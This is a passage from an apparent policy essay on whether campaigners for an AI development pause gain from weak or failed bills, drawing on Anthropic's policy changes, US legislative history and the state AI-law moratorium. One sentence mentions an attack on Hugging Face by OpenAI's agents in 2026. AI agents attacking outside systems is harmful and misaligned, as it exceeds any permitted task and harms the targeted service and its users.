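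GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives two reasons for the change. A company that stopped alone would fall behind less responsible competitors. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky had felt this pressure, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. A legislator offered a conditional pause as a compromise should therefore ask who decides whether the condition holds. If the developer decides, the law gives it the same reason not to declare a model dangerous, and adds penalties if it does so honestly.

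Karnofsky had hoped that such promises would lead to regulation. Several laws now require companies to publish safety frameworks, but in February he saw nothing close to a legal requirement to pause under certain conditions. He had come to think that, in the current political climate, legislators would be much more willing to require practices companies already followed than ones no company had adopted. He still thought governments couldn't leave safety to the companies.

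Anthropic changed its position again that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In late November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay ran from November to January and was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

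After dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, Anthropic briefly did so for one stage of its work. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company doesn't need a binding promise to slow down. But it is less reassuring to someone who wants a pause to last until safeguards are adequate, because the company could end this one whenever it liked.

### Weak rules that prevent stronger ones

Other people think weak regulation is as bad as none. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, make this case in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. They feared a federal law that required companies to disclose basic information but stopped states from demanding anything stricter. Under such a law, companies could carry on as before while pointing out that the government now regulated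 them.

Brennan and colleagues use facial recognition as an example. Around 2019, as more people called for bans on its use in policing and other sensitive areas, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to saying they supported it. Washington State then passed a law that Microsoft backed. According to Brennan and colleagues, the law provided for optional audits and consultation with affected groups, while many advocates had wanted to ban police use altogether.

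The example shows that companies may support a mild law when a strict one is under discussion. It doesn't show that Washington would otherwise have banned police use, and the argument needs evidence of that kind. Brennan and colleagues also call disclosure "necessary, and urgent", so their objection is to combining disclosure with preemption. A weak federal law leaves fifty state legislatures free to pass a better one unless it preempts state law, in which case supporters of a strong law may be better off with no federal law.

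A weak law can also do harm by creating false confidence. Anthropic's October draft required outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but set no standards for them, so they could certify themselves. In Stanciuc's account, Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. If he was right, passing an evaluation would reassure the public but reveal little about the model. The draft required evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but an evaluator hired for its leniency might not find one.

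### Partial steps as a bridge to a pause

Some people who want a full pause still support much smaller measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that the AI Futures Project, a research group, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The group nevertheless called his plan a step in the right direction. It thought the step was too small because it expected the necessary safety work to take many years.

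The group then backed a bill that does much less than a pause. State Senator Josh Becker introduced California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in December 2026. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, from April 2027 it would apply two limits to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations:

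- They could use only a certain percentage of their computing power for frontier research and development.
- For a certain period after last changing a frontier model, they could not use it internally to automate that research.

Lifland and colleagues think this could slow development enough to give governments time to arrange a more durable slowdown. They had advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, so they are not neutral.

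A percentage cap doesn't fix the total amount of computing power a company can use for research. If the limit were 40% and a company doubled its total computing power, it could also double the amount it used for research. The bill is therefore much weaker than a pause, but it has the same purpose of gaining time. That gives supporters of a pause more reason to accept it than to accept a disclosure law, which gains no time by itself. The bill's opponents can fairly reply that developers outside California's reach would also gain time.

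### Why opponents fear the weak version

Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett opposed a pause in the forum debate of September 2023, and both thought governments would adopt a different policy from the one advocates were defending. Belrose expected a realistic pause to bind only some countries, and to restrict software while chips kept improving. The amount of computing a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it would double four times during a ten-year pause, so better chips alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster. If the pause then ended suddenly, developers could use all of that improvement at once. Belrose considered sudden jumps in ability the main danger from AI, and thought safety researchers would be badly prepared for one after years of studying only old models.

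If this is right, removing the chip provisions from a pause bill to win votes could turn a useful bill into a harmful one. Karnofsky shared some of this worry while supporting a global pause. A gradual end to the pause would reduce the jump, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage one.

Barnett feared a pause that never ended. He put the chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no predictable end date, between 10% and 50%. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was meant to last three months, but became part of a plan to close every plant. Barnett expected governments to keep extending a temporary AI pause as well, since nobody could prove that an advanced model was safe. As training became cheaper, governments might need worldwide surveillance to enforce the pause.

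Barnett's argument weighs the same considerations, but some of them count in the opposite direction. If a short pause makes a long one more likely, supporters have another reason to accept the short pause, while Barnett has a reason to oppose it. He was uncertain about a brief pause, not firmly against it, so a fixed end date might win over some people who think as he did. The German case explains why they might not trust the date.

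In 2023, Belrose thought that alignment research was going well and that developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes that optimism harder to defend, but the argument about chips doesn't depend on it. Barnett has had a commercial interest in continued AI progress since 2025, when he co-founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI.

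### Two weakened laws: 1957 and 1946

Some weak American laws were followed by strong ones, while others stayed weak. The civil rights bill that the House passed in 1957 would have let the Attorney General sue over many kinds of civil rights violation, including school segregation. The Senate removed that power and left mainly the protection of voting rights. It also gave officials the right to a jury trial if they were accused of criminal contempt for defying a court order on voting. Southern juries were almost entirely white and were unlikely to convict them. The final compromise let a judge impose only small penalties without a jury.

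Civil rights leaders disagreed about whether to accept the weakened bill. Jackie Robinson, the former baseball player, telegraphed the White House that he could wait a little longer for a meaningful bill. Roy Wilkins of the NAACP, the largest civil rights organisation, supported the weakened version, and Martin Luther King Jr. told Vice President Richard Nixon that it was far better than none.

The Civil Rights Act of 1957 achieved little directly. The Justice Department brought only a handful of voting cases in the first few years after it passed. But Congress passed a somewhat stronger law in 1960 and two far stronger ones soon after. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination in employment and public accommodations. It also let the Attorney General sue to desegregate schools, which restored part of what the Senate had cut from the 1957 bill. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended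 literacy tests in much of the South and sent federal examiners to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% by 1967.

In *Master of the Senate* (2002), Robert Caro presents the 1957 Act as important mainly because it broke the Southern senators' long record of blocking civil rights laws. It also created the Commission on Civil Rights, which investigated complaints and in 1959 recommended federal registrars. The slow lawsuits under the Act showed that suing one county at a time wouldn't work, and the Supreme Court relied on that experience when it upheld the 1965 Act. But the protests in Birmingham and Selma, President Kennedy's assassination and the Democratic landslide of 1964 probably did much more to bring about the later laws, which Congress might have passed without the 1957 Act. Accepting the weak law didn't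 prevent a strong one, but we can't tell from this case how much it helped.

The Full Employment bill of 1945 declared that every American able and willing to work had a right to a job. Each year the President would estimate how much total spending full employment required and how much was likely to occur. If it required $200 billion and the forecast was $185 billion, the President would have to propose ways to fill the $15 billion gap, with federal spending as the last resort.

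The Senate weakened the bill and the House replaced it. The resulting Employment Act of 1946 made it federal policy to promote "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power", but it created no right to a job and no duty to fill the gap. Stephen Bailey's *Congress Makes a Law* (1950) is the standard account. Legislators tried again in the 1970s, and an early version of their bill would have let unemployed people sue for a job. The law Congress passed in 1978 set a target of 4% unemployment but did not guarantee anyone a job.

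Both laws created new institutions, so that doesn't explain the difference, but the institutions had different jobs. The Commission on Civil Rights had to find out where people were being kept from voting, so its ordinary work produced evidence for a stronger law. The 1946 Act set up a joint committee of Congress and the President's Council of Economic Advisers. The Council had to advise the President on the whole economy, and the Act contained no guarantee whose breach the Council could report.

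This reflects how bargaining had changed the two bills. Negotiators weakened the 1957 bill, but it was still meant to let Black citizens vote, and anyone could count how many were registered. The 1946 Act had moved away from its original purpose, because a President could pursue "maximum employment" without accepting that anyone was entitled to a job.

Political pressure also fell in one case and grew in the other. Supporters of the 1945 bill feared that the depression would return after the war. It didn't, and unemployment was only about 4% in 1946. The civil rights movement grew after 1957, and the abuses it protested against remained visible. This difference seems more important, since it is hard to imagine the Commission's reports producing the 1965 Act without the marches. But two cases that are famous for how they ended can't settle the question, let alone provide the percentages for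 the calculation.

The comparison also has limits for AI. Neither law stopped states from going further, so the comparison doesn't show how dangerous preemption would be. The civil rights movement won strong laws seven and eight years after the weak one, and many supporters of a pause think they have less time than that. Even so, the 1957 Act suggests that supporters of a weak bill should ask for a narrow but intact purpose and an office that must publish evidence of how well the law is achieving it. A law under which companies report incidents confidentially provides less of that evidence.

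### Why legislators refuse half-measures

A sponsor who decides to accept a weak bill still has to persuade colleagues, including those who wanted more. The agenda-setter model assumes that legislators vote for any bill that is closer to their favourite policy than the status quo is. Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong tested this assumption in *Rejecting Compromise*. In their surveys of state legislators and city officials, between 13% and 23% rejected a "half-loaf" compromise, a proposal that moves policy only part of the way towards what they want.

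Anderson, Butler and Harbridge ran the main survey in June 2014 and described it in an early paper, *Legislative Holdouts* (2014). They emailed every American state legislator with a public email address and asked what tax on petrol each would choose. Each then saw a hypothetical bill that set the tax halfway between that figure and the state's current tax. In Arkansas, where the tax was 22 cents a gallon, a legislator who wanted 40 cents would have seen a bill for 31. The bill changed nothing else, so the model predicts that everyone would vote for it.

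In the Institute for Policy Research's *Why Do Legislators Reject ‘Half-Loaf’ Compromises?*, 23% of the 257 legislators analysed said they would vote against a hypothetical compromise on petrol that gave them part of what they wanted. Only about 5% of the legislators contacted replied, though the sample resembled the country's legislators in sex and a few other respects. A hypothetical vote on petrol may also be a poor guide to a real one on AI.

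Refusals on this scale can defeat a popular bill. If 60 members of a 100-seat chamber would benefit from a compromise and a fifth of them reject it, only 48 vote for it. In the US Senate, where ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, a bill would need 78 senators who preferred it to the status quo if 23% of them refused to vote for it.

Fear of voters was one of the best predictors of refusal. Legislators who thought their voters were very likely to punish compromise were 21% less likely to support the bill, according to *Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution*, a chapter of the book. In the early paper, Republicans were 23 percentage points more likely to refuse than Democrats, and members of the majority party were 18 points more likely to refuse than those in the minority. Neither the sponsor's party nor the sponsor's use of moral arguments made a difference.

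The researchers also asked respondents whether legislators who shared their view would gain or lose power in future, which is close to asking about the chance of getting more later. Respondents who expected their side to gain a lot of power were nearly 30 percentage points more likely to refuse than those who expected it to lose a lot. This fits the calculation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that legislators refuse because they fear punishment than because they are waiting for a better deal.

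Surveys at a 2017 national meeting of state legislators found that the fear was mainly of primary elections, in which voters choose a party's candidate. *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment*, another chapter, found a similar pattern in Congress. Between 2011 and 2015, Republican House members were more likely to vote against compromise bills if their districts had more supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed compromise. This is only a correlation, and such districts may also have elected members who disliked the bills anyway.

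Legislators' fear that primary voters will punish them for compromising is partly justified. In experiments with a representative sample of the public, most voters, including most primary voters, rewarded a legislator for compromising. But primary voters of the legislator's own party who opposed the particular compromise, about a third of the legislator's primary voters, punished the legislator for it. Campaigners for a pause are likely to belong to such a group, so their threats could stop a friendly legislator from accepting a half-measure that the campaigners would privately prefer to nothing. They can reduce this risk by telling their members before the vote which changes they would accept.

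Anderson and colleagues treat refusal mainly as a failure, and their leading example is the San Rafael Swell in Utah. In 2000 Representative Chris Cannon, a Republican, introduced a bill to close the area to oil and gas exploration and shut some vehicle trails. The Democratic administration and the county's commissioners supported the plan. Some environmental groups wanted full wilderness protection instead, and their allies in the House pressed for stricter amendments. One proposal to turn study areas into protected wilderness failed only because the House adopted a milder substitute by 212 to 211. When the House passed an amendment banning off-road vehicles from those areas, Cannon withdrew the bill.

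Congress included wilderness protection for the area in a 2019 law. For almost two decades before that, the area had far less protection than the 2000 bill offered, and visitors and vehicles kept damaging it. In UC Santa Barbara's *A Recipe for Gridlock*, Anderson, who was an aide to Cannon at the time of the 2000 bill, says its failure felt partly like a personal one.

A holdout could argue that refusing was right, since wilderness protection did come in the end. Suppose the weak law was worth 1 a year and the strong one 3, and that accepting the weak law would have ruled out the strong one. Over 40 years, accepting would have been worth 40. Refusing, and getting the strong law after 19 years, would have been worth 21 × 3 = 63. But nobody knows whether the 2000 law would have prevented the later one, and the damaged carvings won't recover. The result also depends on counting all 40 years.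 If only the first ten years mattered, accepting would have been worth 10 and refusing nothing.

Their second example, the 2017 Republican attempt to replace President Obama's health care law, is less clear. Some conservatives opposed the replacement because it didn't repeal the whole law, and most of the law survived. But the last Senate bill failed by 49 votes to 51, and the three Republicans who voted against it were not holding out for full repeal.

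Private negotiation might make compromise easier. In experiments, state legislators who imagined negotiating in a private meeting said they were more likely to compromise than those who imagined a public one. Anderson would keep only the bargaining private, so that voters could still see the agreement and how their legislators voted on it. Private bargaining over a pause bill would protect its sponsor from supporters who object to every interim concession, but it would also make it harder for those supporters to find out who asked for a higher threshold or a new exemption, and what the sponsor got in return.

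## Tracing what a failed proposal leaves behind

Supporters who refuse a weakened bill, or are never offered one, end up with a failed bill. They often say afterwards that it changed the debate, which is hard to disprove. More specific claims are easier to check. For example, legislators may have put the bill's text into another law, or reintroduced the bill when conditions improved. The bill may also have got experts used to an idea, put members on record, or prompted a president, a court or a company to act.

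### Bills that pass inside other bills

In the 1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill to strengthen federal regulation of car safety. It had 12 cosponsors but never got out of committee. Early the next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill, which used much of Ribicoff's wording and became the traffic safety law of 1966. Anyone counting only the bills that passed would give Ribicoff no credit.

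Researchers can now search for such cases by computer, using methods that resemble plagiarism detection. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) applied them to President Obama's health care law of 2010. It compared each section of the law with each section of every bill that had failed in the same Congress, and found hundreds of matches. Republicans were the first to propose many of the provisions, although none voted for the law. Legislators who vote against a law may therefore still have influenced it.

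Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, extended the search to two decades of lawmaking and looked for "hitchhikers", their term for complete bills that became law as parts of other bills. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, the researchers' own summary, reports that hitchhikers make up about half of all bills that become law. Members introduce some 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and about 300 become law. If those 300 are the bills that pass under their own numbers, counting hitchhikers raises the total to about 600 and the success rate from 3% to 6%.

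Twice as many members can claim at least one success when hitchhikers (bills enacted inside other bills) are counted. Sponsors of hitchhikers are more often in the minority party and outside the leadership than sponsors of bills enacted on their own. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House.

Even the doubled figure is probably too low, because the search covered only complete bills from the same Congress. It would have missed a single section that survived, or a whole bill that legislators revived four years later. The practice also seems to be growing, since Volden and Wiseman (2024) found that most House bills that get out of a Senate committee become law, and that they increasingly do so as part of other measures.

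None of this means a pause bill has a 6% chance, because hitchhikers benefit from being hard to see, and nobody could slip a halt on frontier training into the annual defence bill unnoticed. Its less prominent parts have better prospects. For example, Congress might take the requirement for quarterly reports on data centres from Sanders's March 2026 bill and put it in an energy bill. A text search would find the reused language and the sponsors could fairly claim credit for it, but developers would go on building as before.

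### Reintroduction

In 1979, 1981, 1985 and 1987, Samuel Stratton, a representative from New York, introduced a bill to give federal candidates free broadcasting time. It went to the same committee each time, and only the 1987 version got even a subcommittee hearing.

Stratton's experience was fairly typical, according to *The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller, 2018), a study of 105,636 House bills from 1979 to 2015. González-Aller counted a bill as a repeat if the same sponsor had already introduced one with the same title. After controlling for party, seniority, cosponsors and many other factors, she found that repeats were less likely to leave committee and to pass the House, and that their odds of becoming law were about a fifth lower.

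This doesn't necessarily mean that reintroducing a bill hurts its chances. The easiest bills pass on the first attempt, so the bills that are reintroduced are mostly harder to pass. The method also misses proposals that return under a new sponsor or title, or that pass inside another bill, and these are common ways for an old idea to succeed. The result compares odds, so a sponsor can't use it to work out what share of reintroduced bills eventually pass.

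Policy proposals in Congress generally stay on the agenda for only a short time. Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005) found this in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, using a stratified random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–90 and counting identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal. Jeremy Gelman took seven landmark laws and traced each idea in them back to the first version proposed in Congress. According to a summary by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, ideas that lingered on the agenda usually did so for only a few years, and about 15% of the ideas in the laws arrived at the end of the process. It seems rare for an idea to wait decades and then become law.

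Whether a dead bill comes back depends heavily on its sponsor and cosponsors. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025), which covers 2003 to 2023, found that members were more likely to reintroduce bills with many cosponsors, especially ones who had signed early or sat on the relevant committee. Public and media attention helped too. *The Deaths of Ideas in Congress* (Gelman 2024) found that ideas disappeared more often when their sponsors left Congress, but found no similar pattern when conditions for passing them got worse. For a pause bill, losing its sponsor may therefore be a greater danger than a hostile Congress, and a campaign can prepare for that by recruiting a second sponsor early.

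### Softening up, and going on record

Members also reintroduce bills that they know will fail, partly to get other people used to their ideas. The political scientist John Kingdon called this "softening up" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that advocates did this for years by giving speeches, holding hearings and introducing bills.

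Kingdon's theory of policy change suggests why a failed proposal can still matter. He thought that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely on their own. Occasionally all three line up, perhaps after an accident or an election, and a "policy window" opens briefly. A few weeks is too little time to design a good policy from nothing, so politicians reach for an existing one whose technical faults experts have already debated. If a serious AI accident opened such a window, a pause bill with a tested definition of a training run and a named official to end the halt would be ready for use, while even a popular slogan would still have to be turned into a bill.

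Claims of softening up are hard to test because the theory can explain almost any result. Even when an idea keeps failing, someone can say that its time hasn't come yet. The best check is to compare dated records from before and after the failed bill, such as hearing transcripts, expert reports and agency papers. A change in the objections suggests that the idea has become more familiar, as when critics stop calling a pause absurd and start arguing about whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations. It also helps to check whether people who worked on the failed bill helped draft a later law.

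Going on record is easier to observe but often means less. *Constitutional Amendment Proposals as Position-Taking Activity in the U.S. House of Representatives* examined the amendments that members proposed between 1979 and 2020, when passing one was almost impossible. It argues that members proposed them as a low-risk way to take a position. A senator likewise risks little by endorsing a pause bill that will certainly fail. The endorsement has an effect if somebody uses it later, such as an election opponent or a campaigner who reminds the senator of it before a vote with real consequences. Many House members who voted for the nuclear freeze later voted for the MX missile, having either never faced such a reminder or ignored it.

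### The Equal Rights Amendment

Executives, courts and companies rarely copy a bill's text, so a failed proposal's influence on them is the hardest to establish. The most thoroughly argued example is the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have barred the federal government and the states from denying or abridging equal rights under the law "on account of sex". Supporters first brought it to Congress in 1923. Congress sent it to the states in March 1972, and 38 of them had to ratify it. When an extended deadline ran out in 1982, only 35 had done so, and some of those had tried to withdraw. Three more have ratified since 2017, but the amendment is still not part of the Constitution. *From Founding Fathers to Founding Mothers* recounts that a majority of senators voted to advance it in 2023, but fewer than the 60 needed.

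Yet in the same years the Supreme Court did much of what the ERA's supporters wanted. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, but for a century after its adoption no court had read it to stop a state from favouring men over women. In 1971 the Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to administer a dead person's estate. Other rulings followed, and by 1996 a government needed an "exceedingly persuasive" justification to treat the sexes differently. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had argued several of the early cases as a lawyer, saw "no practical difference between what has evolved and the ERA".

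Siegel (2006), in *Constitutional Culture, Social Movement Conflict and Constitutional Change*, argues that the campaign and its defeat helped produce this "de facto ERA". In her account, each side needed to persuade undecided people, so each adjusted its case to meet the other's best arguments. Many feminists adopted a narrow definition of sex discrimination that left out abortion and same-sex relationships. Many of their opponents, whose best-known leader was Phyllis Schlafly, began to defend traditional family roles in the language of equality. The two sides came to agree, or seemed to, that treating the sexes differently was wrong in a core set of cases. The Court could rule on those cases without provoking a revolt, and its doctrine did not cover the subjects the feminists had conceded.

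David Strauss offered a simpler explanation in a 2001 article, arguing that women's growing presence in workplaces and politics changed constitutional law, and would have done so with or without an amendment. He drew a comparison with the failed Child Labor Amendment, whose aim society also reached by other means. Siegel had already replied to Strauss in *Text in contest* that an account centred on judges leaves out what the women's movement did to change their minds. But the British case supports Strauss. Britain passed a Sex Discrimination Act in 1975 without any campaign to amend a constitution, since it has no single constitutional document to amend.

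Michael Dorf has suggested that the Court's rulings may also have contributed to the amendment's failure. State legislators who mildly favoured the amendment may have decided that it was no longer necessary because the Court was already achieving its aims.

The opinions in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), a case about benefits for the husbands of women in the armed forces, support both sides. Four justices wanted to treat sex discrimination as strictly as race discrimination, and cited Congress's approval of the Equal Rights Amendment as one of their reasons. Three others agreed that the rule on benefits was unconstitutional but refused to go that far, because the states were still deciding on the amendment and they thought the Court shouldn't get ahead of them. The stricter standard never got a fifth vote, and the Court has applied a somewhat weaker test to sex than to race ever since.

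Siegel's argument explains the shape of the doctrine more convincingly than its existence. Social change on the scale Strauss describes would probably have moved the Court eventually. Such change explains less well why the doctrine stopped roughly where the two movements had drawn the line in public, though cautious judges might have stopped there on their own. Rights that rest on interpretation are also easier to lose. In 2022 the Court overturned a precedent of nearly fifty years and ended the constitutional right to abortion.

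Supporters of a pause can't expect courts to do the same for them. American judges could read the Constitution's broad guarantee of equal protection in a new way, but the Constitution has no comparable provision that they could read as limiting training runs.

### The state-law moratorium on AI

The proposal to stop states from regulating AI has failed repeatedly but is still being pursued. It began in May 2025, when the House put a ten-year bar on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. According to *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025), the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bar because companies would have one set of rules to follow. Seventeen Republican governors, civil society groups and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it.

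Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee supported the measure at first, but then said that Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy law before it blocked the states. A compromise that would have blocked them for five years collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted with the majority.

| Date | Form | What it would do to state AI laws | What happened |
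|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Clause in the House budget package | Bar them for ten years | House approved it |
| June 2025 | Senate compromise | Bar many of them for five years | Collapsed |
| July 2025 | Senate vote on the clause | Leave them alone | Clause removed, 99–1 |
| November 2025 | New wording from Republican lawmakers | Preempt their enforcement | Not enacted |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge them in court; withhold some broadband money | President signed it |
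| March 2026 | White House framework | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Sent to Congress as advice |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Preempt those on AI development for three years | Sponsors revised it |
| July 2026 | Proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Treat some as "impliedly preempted" | Opened for public comment |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Preempt new duties on three subjects, with no end date | Referred to committee |
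| November 2026 | New outline of the FRONTIER Act | Preempt weaker laws, keep stronger ones | Not yet enacted |

The 99 to 1 vote understates how strong the proposal was. Leicht, writing the day after in *A Moving Target*, thought the fight had been much closer than the tally suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, nobody had much reason to vote for a clause that was going to fail. Blackburn had also told the clause's supporters roughly what she would want in return for her vote. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Gundani, said the moratorium could come back paired with a broader federal framework. The bills of 2026 tried to combine the two.

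The first attempt came much sooner. Less than five months after the vote, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed. On 11 December, acting without Congress, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

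Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC said the same of the FTC when the agency proposed its policy statement, exactly a year after the Senate vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows these exchanges up to 29 November, when Congress had still not passed a statute and it was unclear whether the courts would rule first.

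The proposal's wording softened as it moved back towards Congress. According to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call examined, the June draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the draft itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. By 19 November Trahan was calling for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The idea of a single national rule has survived, but this version no longer aims to relieve companies of state regulation, as the 2025 moratorium did. Its effect will depend largely on who decides whether a state's law is stronger. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects a patchwork of state laws to continue even after the Democrats' midterm victory, possibly alongside a federal standard.

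Persistence therefore helped the industry's allies, just as it might help supporters of a pause, and those allies had a president who could keep the idea going between bills. But Leicht thought that the 2025 fight had also pushed some policymakers towards regulation. The effects of a failed proposal can include a better organised opposition.

When the Senate rejected an "AI moratorium" by 99 to 1, it voted to let states go on regulating AI, but the ambiguous name makes this easy to misread as a vote against pausing AI. The vote is not evidence of support for a pause either, since a senator can want states to police deepfakes and still want the fastest possible development. Sanders added to the confusion by putting "Moratorium" in the title of his data centre bill. Anyone who cites a vote on a "moratorium" should say in the same sentence what the moratorium would have stopped.

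### Testing a claim of influence

Distinctive shared text is the most solid evidence that one proposal influenced another, especially if it includes a shared mistake. If a bill in 2027 repeated the FRONTIER Act's faulty reference to "subsection (l)", there would be no reasonable doubt that its drafters had copied it. Shared numbers are much weaker evidence. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the later drafters could have taken that figure from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which predates SB 1047.

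Testimony from the people who made the later decision can show a proposal's influence even where none of its text survives. Such testimony is strongest when they spoke at the time, in private or against their own interest. By that standard, the White House memos on the nuclear freeze are better evidence than interviews officials gave years later. A witness's exact words also matter. In her remark about the ERA, Ginsburg compared two results but did not say whether the campaign caused the rulings. The *Frontiero* opinions are better evidence because the justices explained how the pending amendment affected their votes.

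Timing can rule out a causal claim more easily than it can confirm one. The Supreme Court's first ruling against sex discrimination came in November 1971, four months before Congress sent the ERA to the states, so neither the ratification fight nor the amendment's defeat can have caused it. The earlier campaign for the amendment could have, since the House had approved it that October. Events that come in the right order may still be unrelated. So much happened in AI policy in 2026 that something relevant would have followed almost any bill within a month.

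Whether a later change would have happened anyway is usually the decisive question, and the one with the least certain answer. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both gone to court over it, but before any court had ruled. The state might well have weakened the law even if nobody had sued, since Governor Polis had wanted a revision from the start and legislators had been trying to agree on one since 2025. Still, the legal threat may have hurried legislators along, and a supporter of the moratorium could point to the order of events and present the change as a victory for the idea that the Senate had rejected.

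A rough estimate can help avoid overstating such claims. Suppose an observer thinks Colorado had a 60% chance of rewriting its law without the lawsuits and a 75% chance with them. By that estimate, the lawsuits raised the chance by 15 percentage points, a useful contribution but far from the whole result. Reasonable people will disagree about the 60%, but they can at least look at states that nobody sued, or at what legislators were already doing before the lawsuits.

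### The failures people remember

People mostly remember the failed proposals that later became law. Women's suffrage and government health insurance for the elderly failed in Congress many times before they passed, and their supporters now look far-sighted. Historians seldom write about proposals that never passed.

Relying on histories can make us greatly overestimate how often failed proposals eventually succeed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 failed proposals eventually succeed. Histories record 15 of those 20, because each makes a good opening chapter, but only 5 of the other 980. A reader of those histories would find that 15 of 20 failed proposals eventually succeeded, or 75%, when the true rate is 2%. The error comes from which proposals were recorded, so reading more histories of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

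Academic research has a milder form of the same problem. Burstein and colleagues complained that most studies of Congress examine laws that passed, or controversial issues, and so provide little information about the great majority of bills. They drew their random sample to address this. The ERA and the nuclear freeze were unusual enough to become famous, so they provide little evidence about the average failed bill. Siegel herself notes that one can always question how representative a case study is.

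Researchers studying AI policy can avoid this problem by choosing proposals before knowing how they turn out. They could list every AI bill that expires with the current Congress in January 2027, draw 50 at random, and look in 2029 and 2032 for surviving text, reintroductions and later laws. Campaigners can do something similar for a single bill by writing down, on the day a pause bill dies, which effects they expect and by when. They might predict that 20 members will cosponsor the next version, or that a committee will hold a hearing within two years. If none of the effects happen by those dates, the campaigners will have a reason to doubt that the bill changed anything.

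## Judging whether a far-reaching demand helps or hurts moderate ones

Supporters of a bill that can't pass often say it will make a milder bill easier to pass. Others in the same movement worry it will discredit the milder bill. Both groups use the phrase "shifting the Overton window" for several different effects. Researchers have tested some of these effects, mostly by studying protest groups.

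### The Overton window

Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market research institute in Michigan. He arranged the possible policies on a subject by how much government involvement they require. In the Mackinac Center's schooling example, one end of the range is having no government policy on attendance, and the other is compulsory attendance at federally controlled schools. At any given time, politicians can support only the policies in one part of the range, called the window, without risking defeat at the next election.

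Politicians mostly follow the Overton window rather than move it. In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, Overton's colleague Joseph Lehman writes that shifting the window always involves persuading the public to prefer, or at least accept, a new policy. Lawmakers then ratify the change. A crisis can speed this up, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made forced closures and travel bans acceptable almost immediately. The Mackinac Center says that a politician can also move the window by endorsing a policy outside it, but that this is rare.

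Neither account recommends demanding more than you want so that a smaller demand looks reasonable. On Overton's theory, Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence would shift the window only if it helped persuade voters that a ban was acceptable. The window also varies between politicians, because they depend on different voters. Sanders probably risked little in Vermont by proposing the ban, so his proposal is weak evidence of what a senator from a closely divided state could support.

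### How a far-reaching demand could help

A far-reaching demand may make a moderate one seem milder by contrast. A law that requires safety audits may look strict compared with no law but mild compared with a ban, even if no one likes the ban.

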